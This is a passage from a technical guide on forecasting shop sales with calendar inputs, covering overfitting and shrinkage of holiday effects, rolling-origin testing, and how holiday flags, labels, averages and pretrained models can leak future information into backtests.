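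A model with a column for each day of the year fits each day separately, so with one year of records it reproduces the past without any error. Its forecast for 18 December 2026 is the shop's sales on 18 December 2025, adjusted at most for the weekday. Like the seasonal naive forecast, it copies the old day's scatter, which makes the standard deviation of the error 41% higher than necessary. With two years of records it is still 22% higher. Three Fourier pairs would add less than 1% if daily scatter were the only noise.

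Decision trees can do the same, and it is harder to notice. LightGBM's default of at least 20 rows in each leaf prevents a tree from isolating one date in a single series. But in a pooled table of 1,000 products, every date has 1,000 rows. If a power cut halved the shop's sales on 14 November 2025, a tree with a day-of-year column can give day 318 its own leaf and forecast a dip on that day every year. Raising the minimum to 20,000 rows forces each leaf to cover at least 20 dates.

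Data become sparse fastest when a model combines labels. Seven weekdays, twelve months and a holiday flag make 168 cells. In two years, the 84 ordinary cells contain eight or nine days each. The 84 holiday cells share about 20 days, so most are empty and most of the others contain one day. A model with a separate weight for each cell would have to forecast a Friday holiday in December from one date or none.

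### Fewer columns or smaller weights

The simplest remedy is to group holidays under one flag. If ten holidays each occurred twice, a separate weight for each has a standard error of 10.6 units. A single flag for all ten is estimated from 20 days and has a standard error of 3.4. But its weight is wrong for every holiday that differs from the average. If the ten true effects have a standard deviation of 5 units, the typical error with one flag is about 6 units, so grouping is better. If their standard deviation is 30, the error is about 29 and separate weights are much better.

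Longer records reduce the error without any such assumption, as long as habits stay the same. *Know your time series* advises against discarding old data, partly because this can spoil estimates for special events such as Christmas.

Forecasters can also keep all the columns and make large weights costly. Least squares minimizes the sum of squared errors. Ridge regression and the lasso add a penalty to it:

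ridge: Σ (sales − forecast)² + λ · Σ b_j²

lasso: Σ (sales − forecast)² + λ · Σ |b_j|

Here b_j are the weights, usually without the intercept, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If we ignore overlap with other columns, ridge multiplies the least-squares weight of a 0/1 column that is 1 on n days by n/(n + λ). The lasso moves that weight towards zero by λ/(2n), stopping if it reaches zero. With a lasso penalty of λ = 60, the weight of a holiday seen twice goes from −100 to −85. Another holiday seen twice, whose estimate was −12, perhaps by chance, gets a weight of zero and drops out of the model. The Friday weight only falls from 20 to 19.7, because it is estimated from 104 days.

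This is why the lasso can handle far more columns than least squares. Ziel's model for removing holiday effects from past load has 686 columns for the load one to three weeks before and after each hour, and 384 for the hour of the day and of the week, many of which duplicate one another. He chose λ with BIC, a score similar to AICc. Similar lasso models were the most accurate individual models in his forecasting pool. However, the penalty also shrinks effects that are real and large, like the −100 above.

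Many programs first rescale all columns to the same standard deviation. With ridge, this cancels the extra shrinkage of weights on rare columns, because every weight then shrinks by about the same proportion. Prophet avoids this for user-added columns that contain only 0s and 1s, which it doesn't rescale by default, according to Facebook's *Package 'prophet'*.

### Borrowing from other holidays and other shops

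Shrinking a holiday effect towards zero is odd when every other holiday lowers sales. A better target is the typical effect elsewhere. Suppose the shop sold 100 units less than usual on Good Friday in 2025 and 2026, on average, and that across the chain's other shops Good Friday lowers sales by 60 units, with a standard deviation of 30 between shops. Statisticians call this outside information a prior. The combined estimate weights the two sources by their precision:

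weight on the shop's own estimate = τ² / (τ² + v)

τ² is the variance of the true effects between shops, and v is the squared standard error of the shop's own estimate. Here τ² is 30² = 900 and v is 15²/2 = 112.5:

weight = 900 / 1,012.5 = 0.89

combined estimate = 0.89 · (−100) + 0.11 · (−60) ≈ −96

Two observations are enough to outweigh the prior here because the noise is small compared with the differences between shops. If daily scatter were 60 units, v would be 1,800, the weight would be a third, and the estimate would be −73. The method changes uncertain estimates the most. For example, if a shop's December effect is estimated at +12 with a standard error of 6, and month effects in the other shops vary around zero with a standard deviation of 4, the combined estimate is about +4.

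Partial pooling lets each shop keep its own effect but moves it towards the others. A hierarchical model also estimates the common mean from the data. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) points out that this mean can be off even when the forecaster's initial assumption about it is so vague that it has almost no influence.

Prophet uses a prior centred on zero for holiday effects. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026) describes it as a guard against overfitting to rare events, since the effects stay small unless the data strongly support them. With a prior standard deviation of 30 units, the shop's −100 would become −89, the same as with ridge regression at λ = 15²/30² = 0.25. By default Prophet shrinks much less, because its prior standard deviation is 10 on a scale where the highest past demand is 1. Users who want protection have to lower that standard deviation.

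For combinations such as weekday by month, *Priors and parameterizations for Bayesian regression with categorical variables and interactions* (2026) describes a prior in which the effects of all levels of a variable share a scale that the model estimates. If the scale for months is close to zero, all twelve month effects shrink to almost zero. Each interaction has its own scale, so a model can keep the weekday effects and drop the weekday-by-month effects.

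Pooling shops reduces the error in an estimated holiday effect only up to a point, because the shops share the same dates. Suppose each Christmas Day brings a random shock that hits all shops, perhaps through the weather, with a standard deviation of 8 units. Each shop's sales also vary independently with a standard deviation of 15 units. After two Christmases, the standard error of the estimated Christmas effect is 12.0 units with one shop, 5.8 with 100 similar shops and 5.7 with 10,000. Reducing it much further requires data from more Christmases.

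The benefits of pooling vary in practice. Huber compared percentage adjustments calculated separately for each of 1,128 bakery series with averages over all stores of the same type. On special days the averages reduced error by about 3%, which was not statistically significant. *When Does Pooling Pay?* (2025) examines items that sell only occasionally, for which a shared prior should help. On a dataset of car parts, removing the prior improved accuracy by 2.2%. On M5, sorting products into finer groups improved accuracy by 0.6%, while giving older sales less weight improved it by about 9%. The 2025 results concern the general level of demand, and the gain from giving older sales less weight doesn't carry over to holidays. If the weight of old sales halves every three months, last Christmas counts 16 times as much as the one before, so the holiday estimate depends almost entirely on one day's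 sales.

### More inputs for 55 bakery series

Huber's experiment with individual products shows that the same inputs can hurt a model fitted to one series and help one fitted to many series together. The data are 55 series of daily sales, for eleven kinds of bread and buns in five stores over 88 weeks. The stores close on Sundays and public holidays. He trained the models on up to 63 weeks and forecast each of the remaining 150 sales days one day ahead.

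The basic inputs were past sales and variables for the season. The extended set added:

- calendar data: day of the year, month, day of the month, weekday, type of day, public and school holidays, bridge days, other non-working days, and a flag for each special day
- temperature and cloud cover
- opening times and coupon periods
- the type of store, the product category and the neighbourhood, such as nearby schools, shops and hospitals

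Huber measured accuracy with, among others, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error:

SMAPE = 100 · average of [ |sales − forecast| / ((sales + forecast) / 2) ]

If a store sells 100 buns, a forecast of 80 scores 22.2 and a forecast of 120 scores 18.2, so the measure is harsher on forecasts that are too low. These are the results, where lower is better:

| Model | One model per series, basic inputs | One model per series, extended inputs | Pooled, basic inputs | Pooled, extended inputs |
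|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neural network | 22.65 | 23.17 | 22.26 | 21.40 |
| Recurrent neural network | 24.23 | 25.12 | 22.63 | 21.96 |
| LightGBM | 22.86 | 22.54 | 22.26 | 21.49 |

With one network per series, the extra inputs raised the error, which Huber attributes to overfitting. Large misses grew the most, and the feed-forward network's root mean squared error, which penalizes them heavily, rose by 10%. LightGBM improved slightly with the same inputs, perhaps because it can avoid splitting on useless columns. But exponential smoothing, with a SMAPE of 22.19, beat every model that Huber trained on a single series.

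Each single-series network had at most 378 training days, spread over 63 weeks. Most months occur only once in that period, so the month and day-of-year columns can't separate seasonal effects from growth or chance. The store type, product category and neighbourhood never change within a series, so they can't help a model trained on only one. In the pooled data, which is 55 times as large, these columns distinguish the series from one another. The extended inputs lowered the pooled feed-forward network's SMAPE from 22.26 to 21.40, the best result in the table.

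Part of that gain therefore probably comes from the store and product columns. Huber didn't test the calendar columns separately from the weather, coupons and other inputs, and holiday flags have little to explain when stores are closed. The experiment is good evidence that pooled models tolerate many inputs, but weak evidence about any particular calendar column.

Two further tests suggest that pooled models fit less noise. About 150 days of history were enough for the pooled models with extended inputs to beat the statistical methods, and they kept improving as the history grew. When Huber trained the models once and did not update them during the test, the pooled models' errors changed by about 1% or less. The errors of LightGBM models for single series rose by 5% to 15%, a sign that they had learned patterns that did not last.

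### How to test a calendar input

Because these rules of thumb depend on noise levels that the manager can only guess, she should also test each column on days not used to fit the model. A single test period isn't enough, because an outlier or a sudden change of level can make a poor model beat a better one (Svetunkov, 2025, *Rolling Origin*).

For calendar inputs, the rolling origins should cover at least a full year, so that the test includes every month and every holiday. Thirteen origins, 28 days apart, give 364 test days. For the example shop, the first origin is Sunday 7 December 2025 and the last forecast ends on 6 December 2026. At every origin, the manager has to choose the penalty or the number of Fourier pairs again and fit the model with and without the column, using only the sales up to that day. The training period should grow from one origin to the next, because a window of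 fixed length drops an old Christmas whenever it gains a new one.

Her records are long enough to test a weekday column and a general holiday flag this way, but not to properly test a December column or a separate flag for Christmas. At the first origin, they contain only the first seven days of a December and no Christmas. To test those two, she needs a third year of records or the records of older shops in the chain.

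A forecaster should score ordinary days, holidays and the days around them separately. In Huber's larger dataset, exponential smoothing without any holiday adjustment had an average absolute error 4.1 times as high on special days, such as public holidays and carnival, as on ordinary days. Its error over all days was only 1.3 times the ordinary-day error. With the store-type adjustments, these ratios fell to 1.7 and 1.1, and the error dropped by 57% on special days and by 16% overall. Huber also scored the same weekday one week later, to check whether a holiday had distorted the next forecasts. On those days, the seasonal naive forecast had almost three times its ordinary error.

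A year has only about ten public holidays, so the manager should compare the two models holiday by holiday. If a column with no real effect has an even chance of improving the forecast for each holiday, it will improve at least seven of the ten forecasts about 17% of the time, and at least nine only about 1% of the time. Adding products doesn't change these odds much, because their sales come from the same ten dates.

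## Leakage and calendars that are not really known

The rolling tests described so far use the calendar columns as they stand in the table today. This does no harm for the weekday and the month, because they follow from the date by a fixed rule. But someone may have entered or corrected a holiday flag, a promotion or a "special day" label after the forecast origin. A test that uses the later value gives the model information that the forecaster didn't have. This is leakage, and it makes the model's error lower in the test than in use.

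To avoid it, a forecaster should use each calendar input only in the version that existed at the forecast origin:

input for day d in a forecast made on day T = the value for day d on file on day T

A forecast can use calendar corrections that were available before its origin. A forecast made in 2023 should mark 19 September 2022 as a holiday in Britain, because otherwise the low sales of that Monday would look like ordinary demand. A backtest with a forecast origin of 4 September 2022 must leave the day unmarked, because nobody knew about the holiday then.

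### Holidays declared, confirmed or moved at short notice

Queen Elizabeth II died on 8 September 2022. Two days later, the UK government's *Bank holiday announced for Her Majesty Queen Elizabeth II's State Funeral* (2022) made Monday 19 September a holiday throughout the United Kingdom, giving businesses nine days' warning.

Road traffic on the holiday fell to 54% of its pre-pandemic level, from 99% a week earlier, according to government figures reported by The Independent. This drop of 45 percentage points was much larger than the 27-point drop on the Platinum Jubilee holiday earlier in 2022, so even a forecaster with the right holiday flag would have expected too much traffic if she relied on other recent bank holidays. The Independent's *Huge power drop recorded across UK during the Queen's funeral* (2022) also reports that electricity use fell by two gigawatts, according to National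 Grid.

The effect on shops is harder to isolate. The Office for National Statistics found that retail sales volumes in Great Britain fell by 1.4% in September 2022. Many retailers closed for the funeral, but customers were also cutting back because of rising prices, and sales had already fallen by 1.7% in August.

Suppose a British shop with the same sales pattern as the example shop made a 28-day forecast on Sunday 4 September 2022. It would have forecast 100 units for 19 September and sold 20, an error of 80 units. With an average error of 7.1 units on the other 27 days, the average over the horizon is (27 × 7.1 + 80) / 28 = 9.7 units, or a MASE of 0.97. If the forecaster repeats the test today with the same model and a current holiday list, which flags 19 September as a holiday, the MASE is 0.71. For forecasts made at most nine days ahead, the two tests would agree.

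A forecaster's own system may also lag behind the announcement. On 14 September, four days after the government's notice, Xoserve (2022), which runs central data services for Britain's gas market, changed 19 September to a non-business day in its UK Link system. A forecast that took its calendar from such a system on 12 September would still have treated 19 September as an ordinary Monday.

One-off holidays also affect later forecasts. ONS removes the effect of regular bank holidays from its seasonally adjusted series, but it left in the effect of Queen Elizabeth II's funeral. A year later, it still advised caution in comparisons with September 2022. A model that uses sales from 52 weeks earlier has the same problem, because it bases its forecast for Monday 18 September 2023 on the day of the funeral.

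The dates of some holidays are uncertain until shortly beforehand. Several countries confirm the first day of Eid al-Fitr only the evening before, after observers report seeing the new moon. In 2025, Saudi Arabia celebrated on 30 March and Malaysia on 31 March. Suppose a forecaster thinks two consecutive weekdays are equally likely to be the holiday, and a shop sells 20 units on the holiday and 100 on the other day. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 60 for both days, which is off by 40 on each. If she filled in the holiday column afterwards, the model would forecast 20 and 100, with no error. She can enter 0.5 for both days to represent what she knew when she made the forecast.

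Governments also move working days. China turns some weekend days into working days to create longer holidays, and usually publishes the schedule late in the previous year. In March 2019 the government revised that year's schedule, lengthening the May Day break and making Sunday 28 April and Sunday 5 May working days. A forecast made at the start of that March would have treated both as ordinary Sundays.

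Software libraries make this kind of leakage easy to miss. Kreusel and colleagues added holidays to their nine datasets with the Python library *holidays*, using the most precise location they had. Such a library returns the holidays in its installed version, without the date each one became official. This probably mattered little in their study, because they forecast only the next 24 hours and governments rarely declare a holiday with less notice than that. In a 28-day test, the same list would put the Queen's funeral into forecasts made before her death. Installing a release of the library from before the forecast origin reduces the problem.

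### Labels written after the day

In the call-centre study, staff had marked the special days, and some of the marks were for system faults. Someone may have assigned such labels because demand was unusual, so they can leak more than a holiday announced late does.

Suppose the shop's sales vary randomly around their pattern, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 units. At the end of the year, an assistant marks each day that ended more than 30 units above the pattern as "busy" and each day more than 30 units below it as "quiet". About one day in 22 gets a label. A regression with both columns gives them weights of about +36 and −36, and the average squared error in the test falls by about a quarter. The columns are useless for real forecasts because nobody can fill them in beforehand.

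A label based on demand is safe if it uses only earlier demand. Arora and Taylor decided which French special days to flag by looking at the load on the same day a year before, so they could have set the flags in advance. A manager can check a manual label by asking whether the person who entered it could have done so before the day it marks.

Store-opening flags often combine planned closures, such as for Easter Sunday, with unplanned ones, such as for a burst pipe. Zhu and colleagues treat every covariate in their benchmarks as available for the whole forecast period, including the operating status of Seoul's bike rental service. In those data, every hour without rentals is an hour when the service was not running, so the status column alone gives the correct value, zero, for about 220 hours of the test period. This is leakage for any closure the operator had not announced in advance.

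The standardized error in Seoul was 0.324 for Loki and 0.505 for the best model that used only past rentals. Part of this gap probably comes from the status column and part from the measured weather that Loki also received. Comparing Loki with other models that use future covariates is fairer because they had the same information. Zhu and colleagues excluded one obvious source of leakage, the number of customers in each Rossmann store on the day being forecast.

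### Averages that contain the answer

Even if every label was known in advance, a statistic calculated over all dates can carry test sales into the inputs. The label averages of target encoding are the clearest case. If the manager calculates the average over the whole table, including the test day, it becomes:

average for the label = (1/n) · sales on the test day + (1 − 1/n) · average of the other n − 1 days

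Here n is the number of days with that label. The share of the answer that leaks into the column is therefore 1/n:

| Label | Days in the shop's records | Share of the answer in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | 101 | 1% |
| Any public holiday | 19 | 5% |
| Christmas Day | 1 | 100% |

The shop's records up to 6 December 2026 contain one Christmas Day. Suppose a rival was closed that day in 2025 and the shop sold 35 units instead of the usual 20. When the manager tests a forecast from 7 December 2025, her column gives 35 for 25 December because it averages only that day's sales. The model copies the column and makes no error. On 7 December 2025, she would have had no Christmas to average. She could have used the year's nine earlier holidays, which give about 20, and the forecast would have been about 15 units too low. If she keeps the column for Christmas 2026 and the rival is open again,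 the forecast of 35 is 15 units too high.

Kreusel and colleagues avoided this by recalculating the averages for each forecast from the history the model already received. A milder problem can remain when a label occurs only once in that history. The average for that past day then equals its own demand, so the column looks more reliable than it is. This may have contributed to the poor results of separate holiday averages for each weekday. A safer method is to give each past row the average of earlier rows only.

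Scaling can leak in a similar way. In a regression for one shop, dividing all sales by a constant does not change the forecasts, because the weights shrink by the same factor, but in a pooled model it can matter a lot. Suppose a new shop sold 100 units a day in its first year and 200 in its second, which is the test year. The model forecasts sales relative to each shop's average, and for this shop it predicts a ratio of 1. With the first year's average, the forecast for the second year is 100 and the error is 100. With the average over both years, the forecast is 150 and the error is 50, because the scale already contains half of the growth.

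The t0 model of Meyer and colleagues avoids this with running statistics:

input on day t = arcsinh[(sales on day t − μ_t) / σ_t]

training target for day T + h = arcsinh[(sales on day T + h − μ_T) / σ_T]

μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of sales up to day t, and arcsinh is a function that compresses very large values. The target uses the mean and standard deviation from the forecast origin T, so the model has to predict any later change in level itself.

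Seasonal profiles leak test data when a forecaster removes the season from the whole series before splitting it into training and test periods. Suppose December sales were 8 units a day above the yearly average in 2025 and, because of roadworks, 20 below it in 2026. In January 2027 the manager tests a forecast for December 2026. A profile calculated from both years gives −6, which misses by 14 units. The profile from 2025 alone, the only one she could have used at the time, gives +8 and misses by 28. Programs that separate trend from season often also leak test data because they estimate the trend with a centred moving average. With a seven-day window, the trend on the last training day includes three days of test sales.

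### Weather and promotions are not calendar inputs

Future temperatures have to be forecast, unlike weekdays, even though many datasets have equally complete columns for both. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, measured the effect of having less accurate values for the future than for the past. They forecast hourly electricity load one day ahead for New England, California and an anonymous North American utility, with five years of data for each.

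They gave the models first no future covariates, then the exact future values, and then the future values with random noise added. To set the noise level, they fitted a time-series model to each covariate, calculated the standard deviation σ of the model's errors, and used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 5 times σ. They added noise to temperature, dew point, and solar and wind generation, but not to the calendar columns or the New England operator's own day-ahead demand forecast.

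These are the average absolute errors of Chronos-2, fine-tuned on each dataset, and TimesNet, a neural network trained from scratch:

| Dataset and model | No future covariates | Exact values | Noise 0.5σ | Noise σ | Noise 5σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England, Chronos-2 | 464 | 230 | 267 | 337 | 986 |
| New England, TimesNet | 567 | 264 | 273 | 301 | 707 |
| Utility, Chronos-2 | 63.2 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 59.3 | 130.5 |
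| Utility, TimesNet | 72.5 | 51.3 | 53.1 | 56.8 | 122.5 |
| California, Chronos-2 | 567 | 479 | 523 | 590 | 866 |
| California, TimesNet | 698 | 549 | 555 | 572 | 846 |

Exact future weather values cut Chronos-2's error by 51% in New England, 28% for the utility and 16% in California. Noise of σ removed most of the gain for the utility and made the California forecasts worse than those with no future covariates. With noise of 5σ, both Chronos-2 and TimesNet did worse on all three datasets than they had without future values. TimesNet was less accurate than Chronos-2 with exact values but more accurate once the noise reached σ, so choosing between them using exact weather would have led to the wrong model for noisy conditions.

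The noise was independent from hour to hour, whereas a real weather forecast that is too warm at noon is usually too warm at one o'clock as well. The benchmark also doesn't show which multiple of σ matches the error in a real forecast. Because of these two limits, it is better evidence that the danger exists than of how large the loss is likely to be.

Part of the damage probably comes from training on accurate values, because the noise entered only when the models made their forecasts. Suppose each degree above the seasonal norm adds 4 units to a shop's sales, and the temperature varies around the norm with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. A model that ignores the weather then has a weather-related error of 16 units. A model trained on measured temperatures learns the weight of 4. If it receives forecasts whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, its error is 4 × 5 = 20 units,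 which is worse than ignoring the weather. A model trained on old weather forecasts with errors of that size learns a smaller weight:

4 × 4² / (4² + 5²) = 1.56

Its error is 12.5 units. So archived forecasts are better than measurements for training as well as for testing.

A promotion column can leak future information when promotions are decided after the forecast date. Suppose a store manager cuts prices whenever stock piles up after a weak week, and decides on each promotion only two days ahead. The historical records mark every promotion with a 1, so a 28-day test that uses the full column includes decisions she had not yet made on the forecast date. Those entries also contain information about future demand, since she runs these promotions when sales are weak.

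### Leaks inside pretrained models and their benchmarks

Information can also leak inside a model, even when every column in the table is correct. To prevent this, t0 lets information flow from the known-future columns to sales but not back. Otherwise, future sales could leak indirectly through the alternating time and column layers.

Take two consecutive blocks of 32 days, the length t0 uses: block A from 1 November to 2 December 2025 and block B from 3 December to 3 January. During training, the model learns to predict the sales in B from the data up to the end of A. The sales in B are already in the training data because they are inputs for later predictions. If the holiday column could take in sales, the leak would happen in three steps:

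1. The holiday column's summary of block B takes in the sales of block B.
2. A time layer carries that summary back to the holiday column in block A.
3. A column layer passes it on to the sales summary of block A, from which the model predicts block B.

The one-way flow prevents the first step, so the sales of block B never reach block A.

A pretrained model's training data may also include the test data. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025; not the Meyer who led the t0 work), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets through the papers on 22 pretrained models. All but 6% of the datasets had been used to pretrain or fine-tune at least one model. Lag-Llama and Timer, for example, were pretrained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that others used to test Chronos and TimesFM.

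Overlaps between training and test data are hard to find because researchers rename, rescale and resample datasets. One electricity dataset circulates under at least three names, and another is a subset of the Australian data with values divided by 1,000. In documented cases, overlap improved test scores by more than 50%. It could also distort a test of calendar inputs, because a holiday flag can appear not to help if the model already reproduces the series' past holidays from memory.

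A model can gain an unfair advantage without having seen the test series. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and co-authors cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) with daily passenger numbers in Madrid in 2024. Rodrigo and Ortiz trained a model on bus, road and train traffic and used it to forecast metro traffic, which they had left out of the training data. The average absolute error was 439 when the training data stopped before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when the other series continued through it. A metro operator could not use the model with the lower error, because it would need future bus, road and train traffic.

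In Madrid almost all of the training series resembled the metro. To test whether the advantage holds in mixed data, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and co-authors trained a small network on 484 series, only seven of them stock indices, and forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. In one version the seven indices stopped in December 2019. In the other they ran through 2020 and so included the crash at the start of the pandemic. Up to 1 May, the version with the later data had an average error of about 190, compared with 217 for the other, and did better in eight of ten runs. After that the two versions performed almost equally.

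A retail chain can make the same mistake with a pooled model. Suppose it holds back ten shops for testing and trains on all the others up to the present. The training data then include the other shops' sales on 19 September 2022, and a column such as the day of the year lets the model use those sales to predict the ten test shops' sales on that date.

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and co-authors want benchmark designers to use only test data dated after the training data of every model in the comparison, so that no model can have seen it. This makes testing on holidays slow. A model whose training data end in the summer can't be tested on a Christmas until December, and a full year of test data includes only one. The size of the leak in large pretrained models is also still unknown. The comparison of seven encodings by Kreusel and colleagues is less exposed to leakage than a ranking of models, because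 any contamination of a model was the same for every encoding.

### What HopFormer leaves out

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HopFormer*, apply one of the strictest rules for future inputs. Their method first forecasts each series with regressions on covariates, then uses a pretrained model to forecast what the regressions miss. For the two real retail datasets, from Rossmann and the Ecuadorian grocery chain Favorita, they sorted the available columns as follows:

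| Column | Use |
|---|---|
| Year, month, day of the month, day of the year, weekday, weekend flag | Past and future |
| Store and, at Favorita, product family | Past and future |
| Promotions, store openings, customer and transaction counts | Past only |
| Holiday and school schedules without a verified publication date | Not as future inputs |
| Labels for unannounced events, oil prices, undated store attributes | Not as future inputs |

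They explain that "retrospective CSV entries do not prove prior availability." A value in a file downloaded years later doesn't show that anyone knew it at the time. For example, Favorita's holiday file also labels the April 2016 Ecuador earthquake and the days after it as events, though no one knew in advance that the earthquake would happen.

In one of their artificial sales datasets, Zhang and colleagues also removed the stock column, because it records the stock left after the day's sales:

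closing stock = opening stock − sales / 10

If the stock falls from 100 to 88, the shop sold 12 units. A shop that records its stock at closing time has the same leak in its own data.

A forecast can still be useful under a strict rule about inputs. At Rossmann, with a horizon of up to 48 days, the regressions alone had a MASE of 0.686 using only the store and the six date columns. All ten neural networks in the comparison did worse (the best had 0.718), as did a fine-tuned pretrained model (0.748). At Favorita, with a 16-day horizon, the same kind of regression had a MASE of 4.34, compared with 1.68 for the fine-tuned pretrained model, so recent sales mattered far more there.

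The rule does discard good information. German law fixes most public holidays years ahead, so a forecaster in 2014 already knew the dates of holidays such as Christmas. Zhang and colleagues also relax their rule for electricity prices, where they use day-ahead load and generation forecasts. They assume that these were available in time, because the files contain no issue times. A forecaster who records when each value became known can check whether it was available in time, instead of discarding the column or trusting it unchecked.

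### Keeping dated versions and testing with them

The manager can store the calendar as a list of entries with dates and never overwrite one. Each entry has the day it describes, the column, the value, and the day on which the value reached her system:

| Day described | Column | Value | Known from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2022 | UK holiday | 0 | 1 January 2022 |
| 19 September 2022 | UK holiday | 1 | 14 September 2022 |
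| 18 December 2026 | Promotion | 1 | 20 November 2026 |
| 18 December 2026 | Promotion | 0 | 9 December 2026 |

For a forecast made on day T, she takes the latest entry with a "known from" date no later than T. A forecast made on 12 September 2022 therefore uses 0 for the funeral, and one made on 15 September uses 1. Her forecast made on 6 December 2026 includes the promotion planned for 18 December, although she cancels it on 9 December. The test should include that mistake because the real forecast did.

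The same table can hold weather forecasts, with the issue time as the "known from" date. An extra column for the date each holiday was publicly announced can show how much accuracy the manager would gain by updating her calendar sooner.

Most companies have no such history for past years. The manager can rebuild part of it from government notices, old releases of a holiday library and the dates of emails or orders that announced a promotion. Where she finds no evidence, she can keep holidays that the law fixed long in advance and treat the remaining columns as past-only.

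A test with these entries then works as follows:

1. At each forecast origin, build the calendar columns for past and future days from the entries known by then.
2. Calculate target encodings, scales and seasonal profiles again, using only sales up to the origin.
3. Train the model on that table and forecast the horizon. For a pooled model, end the training data of every shop at the origin.
4. Save the table with the forecast, so that anyone can check later what the model received.
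5. Repeat the test with today's calendar and compare the errors.

The difference between the two errors measures how much the later calendar would have flattered the model.

To look for leaks in the calculations, the manager can replace all sales after the origin with random numbers and run steps 1 and 2 again. If any input changes, some calculation uses future sales. This test catches leaks through averages, scales and profiles, and through labels that a program derives from sales. It can't catch a label that a person typed in afterwards or a holiday that a library added later, so she still needs the "known from" dates for those.
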